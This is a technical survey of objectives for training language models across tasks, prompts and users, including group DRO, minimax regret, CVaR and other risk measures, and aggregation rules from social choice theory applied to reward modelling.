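Developers don't always have task labels, and a label such as "mathematics" can cover both trivial and nearly impossible problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) instead sorts prompts into ten groups by how often the model has recently solved them, measured by pass@8, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. A prompt changes groups only after its pass@8 crosses a boundary by some margin, so that random variation doesn't move it back and forth.

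Each group's weight is e^(ηL), where L is a running average of its recent loss and η sets how sharply the weights respond. Group DRO multiplies the weights again at every step, so a group that stays the worst eventually gets almost everything. With a running average, the weights level off when the losses do. The corresponding objective is a soft version of the worst case,

(1/η) log(e^(ηL₁) + … + e^(ηLₙ)),

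which exceeds the highest group loss by at most log(n)/η. With ten groups and the paper's η of 0.65, that limit is 3.5, so the objective need not be close to the worst case.

The loss here is the GRPO loss plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Multi-Task GRPO* argues that this signal can't distinguish failure from success, and the results fit that criticism. The highest weights went to prompts with a pass@8 of about 60% to 90%, not to the group below 10%. If attempts are independent, a pass@8 of 60% to 90% means that roughly 11% to 25% of single attempts succeed, so these prompts are hard but learnable. In the lowest group, fewer than about 1.3% of attempts succeed, so four rollouts, the number used in training, would include a success at most 5% of the time, and the GRPO part of the loss is almost always zero. The method also boosts groups with few prompts, which may be another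 reason the weights favored the higher groups early in training.

Allocating training effort this way raised average pass@8 across several benchmarks from 56.3% with GRPO to 63.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and by about 5 points for models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, success in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

But Panaganti and colleagues got similar gains without changing the weights. Their second method gave groups between 2 and 12 rollouts per prompt, with an average of 4. Their analysis shows that noise is lowest when the number of rollouts is proportional to the square root of a group's variance, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many. This method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 to 62.3%. The gains are therefore weak evidence for the value of a worst-case objective, since better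 use of rollouts can produce them too.

Grouping by success rate also changes what "worst group" means. The lowest group has a low success rate by definition, and a prompt leaves it when its success rate improves. The groups don't show which kinds of request fail, because they mix failed crisis-support prompts with failed geometry problems. Named tasks with weights set by actual success rates are better for a developer who wants to protect particular tasks. Difficulty groups with weights set by the loss suit a developer who mainly wants faster learning on a single kind of problem.

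### Large gains that count for nothing

Maximin depends only on the success rate of the worst unit. Suppose policy H succeeds at rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.44. Its rates are 0.35 to 0.45 higher than C's on three tasks and 0.01 lower on crisis support, but maximin still selects C because C's lowest rate is higher.

If H matched C's 0.45 on crisis support, maximin would rank the two equally, although H would be far better for most users. Leximin would break the tie by comparing their second-lowest success rates, and would select H because its rate is 0.85, against 0.50 for C. To train with leximin, a developer can first maximize the lowest success rate, then hold it at that level while raising the next-lowest.

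This helps only with exact ties, which are rare in measured success rates. With H at 0.44, leximin still selects C. Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking cyclic. Suppose differences below 0.015 count as ties, and the lowest and second-lowest success rates are 0.45 and 0.50 for the first policy, 0.44 and 0.60 for the second, and 0.43 and 0.70 for the third. Then the second policy beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

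Combining the minimum with the mean is a better remedy. *Multi-Task GRPO* starts from the goal of maximizing average reward while keeping any two tasks' rewards within ε of each other. It then replaces this limit with a penalty of ε for each unit of weight that the adversary moves away from equal weighting. The adversary therefore benefits only from taking weight from tasks that are more than ε above the worst one. For success rates, this is equivalent to capping each rate at ε above the minimum and then taking the mean.

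This rule is maximin when ε = 0 and the mean rule when ε = 1. With ε = 0.1, H scores (0.54 + 0.54 + 0.54 + 0.44) / 4 = 0.515 and C scores 0.4875, so a small ε is enough to reverse the choice between them. Among the original three policies, C scores highest when ε is below about 0.12, A when it is above 0.75, and B in between. Gains on tasks that are already more than ε above the worst one still don't raise the score, but the developer chooses ε.

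### Tasks that cannot improve

Maximin is most fragile when one unit can't be learned. Suppose the developer adds a fifth task whose grader rejects every answer. Every policy now has a minimum success rate of zero, so maximin can't distinguish between them, and the adversary puts all the weight on a task from which the model learns nothing. A grader that accepts answers at random causes a similar problem if its task has the lowest pass rate.

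*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) reports this happening in simulated mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. The maximin adversary selected mazes with the lowest current reward, and it quickly filled its collection with mazes where the mouse never earned anything, possibly including some where walls cut off the cheese. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

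The improvement-based weights in *Multi-Task GRPO* wouldn't solve this, because an impossible task has low reward and doesn't improve, and both raise its weight. The sampler would also keep drawing new prompts for that task until it reached its limit.

Using regret solves this problem, at least in principle. If nobody can succeed at the fifth task, the best achievable score is zero, so the regret is zero and the adversary ignores the task. With the specialist scores used earlier, C's regrets are 0.45 on coding, 0.40 on mathematics, 0.35 on translation and 0.05 on crisis support. If the Group DRO update uses these regrets instead of the losses, equal weights become 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.19. Ordinary losses would have moved weight toward crisis support, where C has little left to gain.

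Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed minimizing the largest regret (minimax regret) to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which a model remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese may learn to go to the top left corner if the cheese is there in nearly every training maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so training on the average may never correct this behavior, even though the regret in those mazes can be close to 1.

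They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best average reward under any mix of mazes. The proof relies on one policy being able to act optimally in every maze, which makes the smallest possible maximum regret zero. A model can't always do this when its tasks compete. Among A, B and C, B has the smallest maximum regret, 0.15, so the corresponding guarantee is only that B is within 0.15 of the best specialist on each task.

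In the experiments, the regret-based methods kept a collection of up to 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those. When the cheese was usually in the corner, training on randomly drawn mazes led to the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods led to the right goal when only 1% did. The strongest method also edited mazes to produce similar ones and used the exact best score for each. It worked in all three environments even when only 0.001% of the original mazes could reveal the mistake.

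When the exact best score wasn't available, the methods estimated it as the highest reward the mouse had ever earned in that maze. This failed in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests. High rewards were rare in mazes with few chests, so the methods underestimated the best score there and therefore the regret. The method that edited mazes then did worse than random sampling. A developer who underestimates what is achievable on crisis support runs the same risk.

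All these methods also depend on what the adversary can choose. Sagawa and colleagues report that imperfectly specified groups can still work, but Group DRO can't give extra weight to a failing minority inside a group whose average is good. In the mazes, if the cheese was always in the corner, the adversary could reveal the mistake only when its edits could move the cheese. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a softer worst case that averages the lowest fraction of outcomes. It doesn't need named groups, but it too can only use outcomes in the data.

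## Risk-sensitive objectives that weight the worst outcomes

Formulas called risk measures fill the range between the mean rule and maximin. Banks and insurers adopted them to decide how much money to hold against losses. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) describes how these measures spread from finance to engineering and machine learning.

### Three formulas

CVaR at tail level α is the average over the worst fraction α of cases. With four equally weighted tasks and α = 0.5, this means averaging the two lowest success rates:

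- A: (0.10 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.475
- B: (0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.55
- C: (0.45 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.475

At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean. As α shrinks, CVaR moves toward the minimum and, in this example, reaches it at α = 0.25, where only the worst of the four tasks counts. If the tail ends partway through a task, only the part of that task's weight inside the tail counts.

The quantile, an older measure, uses only the value at the edge of the tail. At α = 0.5 it is 0.85 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.50 for C, so A ranks highest, and would even if it never succeeded at crisis support. Royset also criticizes the quantile for not measuring how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

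The entropic objective counts every task but gives exponentially more weight to low success rates:

−(1/t) log(v₁e^(−tp₁) + v₂e^(−tp₂) + … + vₙe^(−tpₙ)), with t > 0.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies the same formula for losses. The formula approaches the mean as t approaches 0 and the worst case as t grows. Apart from a constant, it is the soft worst case that Panaganti and colleagues applied to groups of prompts. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how the formula ranks policies, so unlike the log rule, it can handle the negative scores that reward models produce. But it gives little extra priority to the very lowest success rates. With t = 5, a task at 0.001 gets only 5% more weight than one at 0.01, whereas the log rule would give it ten times as much.

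The mean-minus-variance objective subtracts λ times the variance of the success rates from their mean. For small t, the entropic objective is approximately the same thing with λ = t/2. All three formulas move from A through B to C as they become more cautious:

| Objective | Selects A | Selects B | Selects C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α above 0.75 | α from 0.31 to 0.75 | α below 0.31 |
| Entropic | t below 0.7 | t from 0.7 to 16.5 | t above 16.5 |
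| Mean minus variance | λ below 0.39 | λ from 0.39 to 7.4 | λ above 7.4 |

A serious flaw of the variance penalty is that it treats unusually good results like unusually bad ones. Its slope for a task, relative to the mean rule, is 1 − 2λ(p − mean). For policy A with λ = 3, the slope is 4.6 for crisis support, −0.5 for coding and −0.2 for mathematics, so training would push the model to get worse at coding and mathematics. Using the standard deviation instead doesn't remove the problem. Royset gives an example of two cost distributions that are mirror images with the same mean and standard deviation. Costs reach 1 under the first and never exceed 1/3 under the second, yet a penalty on spread is the same for both. The average of the worst fifth of costs does distinguish them, at 0.40 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

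*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) proposes minimizing the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a limited distance of equal weights. This objective approximates the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The weights can't be negative, so doing worse on a task never improves the objective. The objective is also convex whenever the loss is, which isn't generally true of a direct variance penalty.

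### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR also equals the worst weighted average in which no case counts for more than 1/α times its normal share, a standard result used in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020). With four equal tasks and α = 0.5, each task can have a weight of at most 0.5. The worst average puts 0.5 on each of the two lowest-scoring tasks, which gives 0.55 for B, as before. Group DRO is the same objective without the cap on weights.

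This suggests a way to choose α. If a developer doesn't know what mix of tasks users will bring, but is confident that no task will be more than twice as common as in the training data, they can use α = 0.5. CVaR is then the lowest average success rate that any such mix could produce.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies the same cap to subgroups, whose shares can be unequal. A small share limits how much weight a rare task can receive. If crisis support has its traffic share of 0.0015 and the other three tasks split the rest, then at α = 0.1 the adversary can raise its weight only to 0.015. The remaining 0.985 goes to translation, so A still outscores B, 0.84 to 0.70. B scores higher only when α is below 0.0045. A developer who wants CVaR to protect a rare task should therefore give the task a larger share first.

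Small batches underestimate CVaR on average because they often miss the worst cases. Suppose 1% of cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have none. CVaR at α = 0.01, the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, is then 1. But a batch of ten contains a bad case less than 10% of the time, so its CVaR averages only about 0.1. Levy and colleagues prove that for convex losses this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn) for batches of n cases. The number of gradient computations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/α, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. In their image-classification experiments, though, the error was negligible even with batches of ten.

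### Averaging first or taking the tail first

A policy can always fail on certain prompts, which is a risk across units, or occasionally give a bad response to any prompt, which is a risk across rollouts within a unit. An objective can reduce one of these risks without reducing the other.

Suppose a grader gives rewards between 0 and 1, there are two equally common prompts, and α = 0.5. On either prompt, policy R earns 1.0 half the time and 0.2 otherwise. Policies S and T each earn the same reward every time they answer a given prompt.

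| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average each prompt, then take the worse prompt | Take the worse half for each prompt, then average | Pool all responses, then take the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.0 or 0.2 | 1.0 or 0.2 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| S | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

All three objectives are "CVaR at α = 0.5", but a different policy comes first under each. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives a general form, with one risk measure within each group and another across groups, so a developer can choose how cautious to be at each level.

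The order matters even more when rewards are only 0 or 1. The worst fraction α of responses to a prompt then contains nothing but failures unless the failure rate is below α, so the tail average within a prompt is

max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

This is zero until p exceeds 1 − α and then rises with slope 1/α. At α = 0.5, if every prompt within a task has the same success rate, policy A gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 on the four tasks, for an average of 0.60. B averages 0.375 and C gets zero. Taking the tail first therefore selects A, and improving crisis support doesn't raise the objective until more than half of the responses succeed. Pooling all the responses is no better, because the result depends only on the overall failure rate, as under the mean rule. With pass-or-fail rewards, a developer who wants to protect weak tasks has to average before taking the tail.

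*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for training agents that must adapt to many different tasks. The algorithm runs several rollouts of each task and averages their rewards. It then selects the fraction α of tasks with the lowest averages and trains on all the rollouts of those tasks, including the good ones.

They also prove that this order makes the gradient easier to estimate. If the tail consists of individual rollouts, changing the policy changes how probable each one is, so some enter the tail and others leave it. The baseline subtracted from the rewards then has to equal the reward at the edge of the tail. Any other baseline biases the gradient, sometimes enough to reverse it. If the tail consists of tasks, any of the usual baselines works, because changing the policy doesn't change how often each task comes up.

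### What training on the tail neglects

CVaR gives no weight to anything above the tail. At α = 0.5, policy A's success rates on coding and mathematics could fall from 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.85 without changing its score of 0.475. Its score would fall under a mixture of CVaR and the mean, which *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* uses as one of its examples. It would also fall under the entropic objective, which gives every task some weight.

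It also wastes data. If α is 0.05, the algorithm uses only one of every 20 rollouts the model generates, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. Greenberg and colleagues found that discarding the better tasks failed entirely in several simulated movement problems. Another version learned which tasks were hard and sampled them more often, so it could train on every rollout. This version improved the worst outcomes in all of those problems, and in some experiments it also raised average reward.

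When bad responses are rare, even the worst responses in a batch may be acceptable, so sampling hard prompts more often doesn't help. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) instead trains a second model to propose low-reward responses, which provide the learning signal that ordinary samples lack.

Training on only the worst rollouts can discard the successes that the algorithm needs to learn from. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this blindness to success and demonstrates it in a maze. A short path to the goal crosses a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard demands a payment that averages twice the reward for reaching the goal. A longer path avoids the guard. The short path has the higher average reward, but the long path has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05. Early in training, the agent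 met the guard or never reached the goal in all of the worst 5% of episodes, so the algorithm never learns from an episode in which the agent took the long path to the goal.

Training can then stop completely. At one point, 90% of episodes ended with the same low reward. Every episode in the tail therefore had the same reward as the tail's edge, so subtracting the edge left zero for all of them and gave no learning signal. Pass-or-fail rewards constantly produce such ties. In an example with α = 0.05, batches of 400 and a tie among the worst 25% of episodes, the probability of escaping the tie within a million steps is below one in ten million.

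The remedy in the maze was to start with α = 1, which is ordinary training, and lower it gradually. The algorithm also sampled episodes with a guard more often, so that its training data included successful ways of handling difficult conditions.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied this schedule to RLHF. They started from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and at first trained on every response in the batch. They then steadily reduced the number of responses used for each update until only the worst fraction α remained. These were the lowest-scoring responses across all prompts in the batch.

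The models are small by current standards, and most experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. One task was to continue a film review so that it sounded positive, and two others were to continue online text without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Fine-tuned starting model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
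|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Chaudhary and colleagues sorted the film-review and Jigsaw prompts by how negative or toxic they were. The risk-averse model scored higher than ordinary RLHF across the range, including on the riskiest prompts. The size of the gap on film reviews is uncertain, because the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the risk-averse version also scored higher, at −1.11 compared with −1.51 for ordinary RLHF.

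Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Some of the gains also look superficial. Given a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model continued by calling the acting fantastic. Because the scores are averages over difficult prompts, they are better evidence about risk across prompts than about rare bad responses to ordinary prompts.

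A model trained this way has one fixed degree of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made α an input, so that whoever runs the model can choose it for each use. A small added network adjusts some of the model's parameters according to α. Their training method relies on another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = the maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × the average of max(0, η − reward)].

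The best η is the value at the edge of the tail. For policy B's four success rates at α = 0.5, that value is 0.70, and only crisis support falls below it, by 0.30. The average shortfall across the four rates is 0.075, so the objective is 0.70 − 0.075/0.5 = 0.55, as before. Liu and colleagues train a second network to predict η for each prompt and α, so they don't need to rank the responses in a batch. They take the tail within each prompt and then average over prompts. They attribute the same objective to Chaudhary and colleagues, but that earlier algorithm pools responses across prompts, which gives a different objective.

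They trained a 70-million-parameter model at five tail levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. For comparison, they trained separate models at fixed levels with the earlier algorithm. The table shows CVaR at two test levels.

| Training | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
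| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On film reviews, training on the worst tenth seems to have reduced broader performance somewhat, although the standard deviations of about 0.25 over five runs make this uncertain. On harmlessness, the model trained on the worst tenth did better at both test levels, so there was no tradeoff. The adjustable model roughly matched the better fixed model in every column and took about 8% longer to train than a fixed one.

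Tail risk can also be controlled without training, by filtering a model's responses. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to each prompt and discard those that an automatic scorer rates above a harm threshold. They use human ratings to set the threshold so that the CVaR of human-rated harm stays below a chosen limit with high probability, provided that new prompts resemble the rated ones. If no response passes, the model declines to answer, so a strict limit leads to more sampling and more refusals.

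### Making tail risk predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, instead train a model so that a small test set predicts its worst behavior on a large one. A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts before releasing it to users who will send billions. The developer can forecast the worst case by scoring how close the model comes to failure on each test prompt and extending a line through the highest scores. This forecast can be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore use the forecast's error as a training loss.

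CVaR and DRO lower the worst scores without making them easier to predict. Training a model to be predictable can also make it consistently dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the highest probability that a model would leak a secret password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5 as the forecast improved. The main method therefore discards any part of a gradient that would raise an individual prompt's risk score.

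With this safeguard, training on the password task cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training directly against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. But in a grid of cells with rare traps, simply maximizing reward improved the forecast by a factor of 15, compared with 14 for the safeguarded training.

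Results were more modest on toxic prompts from real users. The main method made the model's replies collapse in early runs, but a gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and training required large sets of prompts like those expected in deployment.

### Best-of-k objectives seek risk

The same formulas can favor the best outcomes instead. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes left-CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, from right-CVaR, the average of the best. It recommends right-CVaR for discovery, where one exceptional candidate can make up for many poor ones.

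Pass@k is risk-seeking in this sense, because one success makes up for any number of failures. A model that succeeds on only a quarter of its attempts already has a pass@16 of 0.99, so reducing its failures would barely raise the objective, even if those failures are harmful rather than useless.

Pass@k seeks risk within each prompt but avoids it across prompts, because it gives more weight to prompts with low success rates. With pass-or-fail rewards, seeking risk within each prompt therefore favors the prompts the model does worst on, and avoiding it favors those the model does best on.

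Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) use a softer version in *DecompRL*, β log(average of e^(r/β)), which is the entropic objective with t = −1/β. It approaches the mean reward when β is large and the best reward when β is near 0, and for suitable β it behaves like a mixture of pass@k for many values of k. They compared training methods for a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. With a budget of 1,000 tokens per problem, the model solved 15% of problems after pass@8 training, 18% after ordinary GRPO and 19% after training with the soft version. With 500,000 tokens, it solved 46% after training with either pass@8 or the soft version, and 44% after GRPO. At budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, GRPO did one percentage point better than the soft version, so the gain from seeking risk was small and depended on being able to check many attempts.

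## Combining the preferences of users who disagree

When users want opposite answers to the same question, better training can't remove the conflict, as it can between tasks. Even with the best possible policy, the aggregation rule determines which users get the answer they want.

Suppose users ask a model to comment on their writing. Half want blunt criticism and half want encouragement. The developer can train the model to use one of three styles. The table shows each group's satisfaction with each style, assuming both groups use the same scale from 0 to 1.

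| Style | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.95 | 0.25 | **1.20** | 0.238 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 | **0.315** | 0.45 |
| Gentle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | **0.50** |

### Arguments for the sum, the minimum and the product

The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use it to justify weighted sums in alignment. The theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that the social ranking also follows expected utility, and that the social ranking treats two gambles as equal whenever every person is indifferent between them. The social ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. The indifference assumption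 makes the social value of a gamble depend only on those utilities. The expected-utility assumptions make a fifty-fifty gamble worth the average of its two outcomes, both for each person and socially. Only a weighted sum meets both conditions.

The theorem leaves the weights open. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average utility. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the sum of utilities ignores how fairly chances are shared. If each of two equal groups finds the other's preferred answer worthless, the sum is the same whether the model always gives group 1's preferred answer or chooses by coin toss, though most people would call the coin toss fairer.

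The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing rules without knowing who they would turn out to be, but he denied that they could assign probabilities to the possible positions. He thought they would pick the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best. He considered this caution reasonable when the probabilities are unknown, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and the alternatives include outcomes that nobody could accept, and he was writing about a society's basic institutions. A developer usually knows roughly how many users want each style, and harsh comments on a draft are tolerable, so Rawls's argument gives little support for choosing the gentle style. It would give more if blunt answers put some users in danger.

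In 1950, the mathematician John Nash studied bargaining between two parties who each have a fallback, which is what they get if they fail to agree. He set four conditions for the agreement. No other option may be better for both parties, parties in identical positions must do equally well, the scale of either party's utilities must not matter, and removing options the parties did not choose must not change the agreement. Only one rule satisfies all four, and it maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains that when the parties divide money, each gets the value of their fallback and they split the rest equally. If two people divide $100, and one could get $40 elsewhere and the other nothing, the first receives $70 and the second $30.

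The products in the table assume that both fallbacks are zero. If group 1 could switch to another assistant that it rates at 0.50, the product of gains would be 0.113 for the blunt style and 0.090 for the balanced one, so the blunt style would win. If only group 2 had an alternative, rated at 0.40, the gentle style would win. In both cases the group with the alternative gets its favorite style and the other group gets less. This may describe how people bargain, but it is hard to defend as a way to treat users. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on two-player games, sets each player's fallback at that player's lowest payoff in the game. The equivalent for a chat model is the worst response to the prompt, which doesn't depend on what else the user could buy.

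Group size also matters. If group 1 makes up 80% of users and every user counts equally, average satisfaction is 0.81 with the blunt style, 0.65 with the balanced one and 0.50 with the gentle one. If each group's gain is raised to the power of the group's share of users, the product also selects the blunt style once group 1 exceeds about 66% of users. Both rules therefore neglect small groups, though the product does so less readily. Maximin ignores group size. It selects the gentle style even if group 2 is one user in a thousand, which gives that user 0.25 more satisfaction than the blunt style would and everyone else 0.45 less.

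Setting a floor on each group's satisfaction avoids both extremes. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive procedures that maximize a weighted sum while limiting how much any person or group can lose. In the example, requiring satisfaction of at least 0.40 for both groups rules out the blunt style. The balanced style then has the highest average as long as group 1 makes up more than a fifth of users. Someone still has to choose the floor, but a floor is easier to discuss than an exponent.

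### What a pooled reward model maximizes

Many developers never choose among these rules. They pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, which is itself an aggregation rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another randomly chosen response.

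The proof is short if people compare every pair equally often. Write r(a) for the fitted score of response a. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins match its observed wins:

sum over b of 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) = sum over b of the observed probability that a beats b.

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with more observed wins must have a higher score.

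The model thus averages users' choice probabilities, which don't measure how much each user gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but hurts the low-income students a lot.

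Suppose 19% of users have low incomes and value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0. The other 81% value the grant information at 0 and other content at 0.1. Suppose also that a person whose utilities for two responses differ by d picks the one they prefer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), with β = 5. Low-income users then choose the grant information 99.3% of the time, and the others choose it 37.8% of the time. Overall it wins 49.5% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower than the alternative, even though its average utility is higher, at 0.19 versus 0.081.

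The curve that links utility to choice causes this. A preference of strength 0.1 moves the choice probability 12 percentage points away from one half. A preference ten times as strong moves it only 49 points, so it counts about four times as much instead of ten.

Sometimes the damping does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled model ranks responses by average utility if people's disagreements look like the same random noise for every response. They also point out that giving full weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But they prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

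### How much average welfare pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible damage by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the formula above.

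If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This factor compares how much a very weak preference and a maximal one move the choice probability per unit of utility. At β = 5 these are 1.25 and 0.493, and their ratio is 2.53. The proof uses a population like the one in the grant example, with the minority just large enough that every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. The data then look the same whichever response the minority needs, so a developer can only guess.

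Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. The name refers to Nash's work on equilibrium in games and is unrelated to the product rule. RLHF does worse. If drift from the starting model is unconstrained, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the factor above, or 6.4 at β = 5.

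When RLHF has to keep the model close to its starting point, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof suggests the following example. There are three responses, K, L and M, and β = 10. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, but one person in 5,000 values only L, at 1. Almost every comparison involving K or L is against M, which nearly always wins. K beats M in 0.0223% of comparisons and L beats M in 0.0245%, because of the rare person who values L, so L gets a higher score than K. If the starting model almost never writes M and has to stay close to its old behavior, RLHF can only choose between K and L. Pooling the comparisons makes it pick L, which favors a tiny minority over everyone else and has an average utility 500 times lower than K's.

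The example requires people to compare responses that the model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, focus on this mismatch and on clipping extreme rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They describe RLHF in the subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about old or borrowed comparison data.

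Asking the same people more questions would address the lack of information, because repeated choices show how strongly a person feels. Few datasets allow this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

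### Learning a separate reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early attempt to stop pooling. They first proved a lower bound on what a minority loses. The distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a group's own model is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much its preferences differ from other people's, and D is a bound on the size of the model's inputs. This holds even with unlimited data, and a similar bound applies to the trained policy. But the bound only doubles as a group shrinks from half the population to almost nothing, so it says little about how quickly small groups lose out.

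In their experiments, they trained a single reward model on comparisons from two groups of simulated users. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

The proposed method starts with several reward models. It assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's comparisons, refits each model on its users, and repeats both steps. It then trains the policy by maximin, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews, while maximin training produced short, positive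 ones. These wishes don't conflict, so the test is more like serving two tasks than serving people who want opposite answers.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. The sorting step placed every user correctly after four rounds. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, acting as the judge for each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

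| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first group ten times as large | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| Maximin | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

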